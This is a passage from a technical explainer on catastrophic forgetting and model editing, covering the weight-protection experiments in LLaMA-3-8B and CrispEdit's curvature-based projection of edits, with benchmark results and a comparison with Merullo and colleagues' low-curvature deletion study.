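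Lin and colleagues measured the shift in LLaMA-3-8B as the intersection over union between the first set of protected weights and later sets. Because the sets are the same size, this value also determines the share of weights that the method had replaced.

| Share of training completed | Intersection over union | Protected weights replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78.3% | 12% |
| 50% | 62.1% | 23% |
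| 75% | 51.4% | 32% |
| 100% | 44.7% | 38% |

Lin and colleagues write that the method replaced more than half of the original weights, but it replaced only 38% if the 44.7% overlap is the share of all weights on either list that appear on both. More weights were replaced in the upper layers. Some of the turnover probably reflects the change of task, since the model learned mathematics, programming, logic and dialogue in stages, and the top 1% lists for three of these tasks overlapped by only 28% to 42%. Some may also be sampling noise, which comparing two lists from the same point in training would have revealed.

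Old gradients also soon drop out of the running average. With the chosen setting, those from 500 steps ago contribute under 1% of the total, so soon after a switch to a new task, the method protects the weights that matter to that task. These weights may still be useful to the old task. When the researchers added small random changes to sampled weights and measured the loss on an old task, the loss had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.75 with the scores throughout training. This makes sense if tasks share many important weights. Even the least similar pair of tasks shared 44% of their top weights, compared with 1% expected by chance.

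In LLaMA-3-8B, the average loss of performance on earlier tasks was 9.4% with ordinary training, 5.1% with a fixed set of frozen weights and 4.7% with the changing set. Freezing a fixed 1% of the weights therefore gave most of the reduction. Accuracy on GSM8K was 55.6% with ordinary training, 59.2% with the fixed set and 61.8% with the changing set. Rescaling the fixed scores within each layer gave about half of the changing set's advantage over the fixed set on a combined measure of performance on all tasks.

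### CrispEdit's constraint on lost ability

Model editing changes particular facts or behaviors in a trained model. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, state the aim as a constrained problem, which is to minimize the loss on the edits while keeping a measure of damage on a reference set below a small limit:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

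The obvious measure of damage is the change in the reference loss. Its second-order expansion contains the Hessian, but also a gradient term unless the model is at a minimum. CrispEdit therefore uses a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the change that is linear in the network's output scores $f$. For one example with loss $\ell$ and original weights $\theta_0$,

$$D=\ell(f_\theta)-\ell(f_{\theta_0})-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\cdot(f_\theta-f_{\theta_0})$$

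The chain rule gives its first and second derivatives:

$$\nabla D=J^{\top}\big[\nabla\ell(f_\theta)-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\big]$$

$$\nabla^2D=J^{\top}AJ+\sum_m\big[\nabla\ell(f_\theta)-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\big]_m\nabla^2f_m$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores and $A$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to them. At $\theta=\theta_0$, the bracket is zero, so the gradient vanishes and only $J^{\top}AJ$ remains. Its average over the reference set is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and for a small change $\delta$,

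$$D\approx\frac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta$$

This holds whether or not the model has finished training. In the ordinary Hessian, the second part generally remains.

For a language model's usual loss, the labels cancel out of $D$, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. The constraint therefore preserves the model's predictions, whether right or wrong, and can miss small rises in the loss. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.59 when there are only two possible answers, the loss rises by 0.017 but the divergence is only 0.0002. Over many examples, these changes in loss cancel if the labels occur as often as the model predicts.

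### Projecting the edit with K-FAC

To satisfy the constraint, CrispEdit removes the high-curvature part of each training gradient. It estimates $G$ for each layer with K-FAC, sorts the directions by curvature, and blocks updates along the top directions that together account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total curvature. Merullo and colleagues used the same kind of threshold to decide which components of the weights to keep.

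Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the eigenvectors of K-FAC's output and input factors, and let $Q$ be the layer's gradient matrix. The projected gradient is

$$Q_{\text{proj}}=U\big[(U^{\top}QV)\odot M\big]V^{\top}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The mask $M$ has a 1 for each direction the edit may use and a 0 for each closed one. The formula converts the gradient into K-FAC's coordinates, deletes the forbidden entries and converts it back.

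In the earlier two-by-two K-FAC example, the curvatures were 9, 3, 3 and 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, only the direction with curvature 9 is closed, which raises both weights into the first output together. If the edit's gradient would raise $W_{11}$ alone,

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad Q_{\text{proj}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The predicted damage from a step of this size falls from 3 to 0.75. The second weight now moves to offset the first, which elastic weight consolidation prevents.

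The projection matrix for a 4,096 by 11,008 layer would take up 8 petabytes, as much as the full Fisher block. Instead of building it, CrispEdit stores the two eigenvector matrices, which hold 138 million numbers in total, and a mask with 45 million yes-or-no entries.

The guarantee is weaker with Adam, the optimizer used in the experiments. The published algorithm projects the gradient onto the permitted directions before updating the weights, but Adam then rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can move the step partly outside those directions.

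AlphaEdit, an earlier method, allows only changes that leave a layer's output the same on the reference inputs. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such change also has zero curvature in $G$, while some other changes with zero curvature alter the layer's output without affecting the output of later layers. The proof covers only changes with exactly zero curvature, but both methods use approximate cutoffs in practice.

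### How well the edits worked

The researchers first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough that the exact Hessian can be computed. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Projecting with the Hessian gave the best balance between the two tasks. The GGN was nearly as good, and K-FAC and EK-FAC gave results reasonably close to the GGN's. A projection based only on layer inputs did worse.

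They then applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, changing one feed-forward matrix in each of five layers. They estimated the curvature from 10,000 Wikipedia samples. Another language model judged the edited model's free-form answers. The table shows percentages for edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The last column averages the scores on five tests of general ability, which cover exam knowledge, following instructions, truthfulness, science questions and arithmetic.

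| Method | Edited answers correct | Correct after rewording | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 43.1 | 51.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 60.6 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 16.3 | 64.2 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 9.1 | 7.4 | 63.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.0 | 63.8 |

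The other baselines were MEND, which predicts weight changes with a second network, and Adam-NSCL, which projects updates using layer inputs. With prompts that included an explicit request for an answer, CrispEdit got 79.4% of the edits right on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and 77.0% on WikiBigEdit. With only the question, it got 57.4% right on ZsRE, 38.4% on CounterFact and 28.4% on WikiBigEdit.

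Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of general ability below 1%. For LLaMA, the losses on the three datasets were 0.1 to 0.8 points. But each test used 200 examples, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. Several baselines preserved general ability as well as CrispEdit did, but fewer of their edits succeeded.

The claim does not hold for the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the same average fell by 4 to 7 points. After the ZsRE edits, its instruction-following score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, though arithmetic was unharmed.

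The reference set can be small. GSM8K accuracy was 73.5% before the ZsRE edits. With $\gamma=0.9$, accuracy after the edits was 50.0% without projection, 57.5% with 10 reference samples and 74.0% with 50. Using up to 100,000 samples brought no further gain. A version for edits that arrive in batches averages each batch's K-FAC statistics into the stored factors, so that later edits also avoid directions that earlier ones rely on.

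### Are low-curvature directions free to change?

CrispEdit changes low-curvature directions and arithmetic survives, whereas deleting the weights' components along such directions cost OLMo-2 a third of its accuracy on GSM8K. The two experiments are otherwise fairly similar:

| | Deletion (Merullo and colleagues) | Editing (Ikram and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
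| Matrices changed | Two in each of layers 23 to 25 | One in each of layers 19 to 23 |
| Data for the curvature | About 20 million tokens of training text | 10,000 Wikipedia samples |
| Share of curvature protected | 60% | 70% or 90% |
| Change to the remaining directions | Set to zero | Trained on 3,000 edits |
| GSM8K before and after | 67.5, 44.7 | 73.5, 74.0 to 76.5 |

The choice of data probably doesn't explain the arithmetic results. Wikipedia contains few worked calculations, so CrispEdit should also have done badly if the cause were a lack of arithmetic in the sample. The stricter threshold doesn't explain the results either. When Ikram and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.6, the same share that Merullo and colleagues protected, GSM8K accuracy was still at least 75% on all three sets of edits.

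The size of the change may be a better explanation, because the predicted increase in loss grows with the square of that size. Along a direction of curvature 0.01, deleting a component of size 4 raises the loss by 0.08, while moving it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005. Deletion also removes every low-curvature component at once, including those that rare skills depend on, while an edit moves the weights only as far as needed to store the new facts. But Ikram and colleagues don't report how far the language models' weights moved, so this comparison remains theoretical.

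In their threshold tests with $\gamma=0.5$ and the same Wikipedia data, GSM8K accuracy was 77.5% after the ZsRE edits and 72.5% after the WikiBigEdit edits, but 43.5% after the CounterFact edits. The permitted directions were the same each time, so the damage depended on how training changed the model within them. This is some indirect evidence that the kind of change explains the arithmetic results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the change's size from that of its direction, and the two studies also used different models.

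For rare facts, the choice of tests may explain the apparent conflict. Merullo and colleagues tested recall of obscure facts, which CrispEdit's five general tests don't measure. A separate score measures whether the edited model still handles related facts that the edits should leave alone. It fell from 89.4% to 55.2% on CounterFact and from 37.8% to 32.3% on ZsRE, but rose on WikiBigEdit. The drop on CounterFact could come from false facts spreading to similar subjects rather than from the loss of rare facts. Running PopQA, the recall test that Merullo and colleagues used, on a CrispEdit model would show whether rare facts survive. Moving the low-curvature components towards zero in small steps would show how much they can change before the model gets worse at arithmetic.
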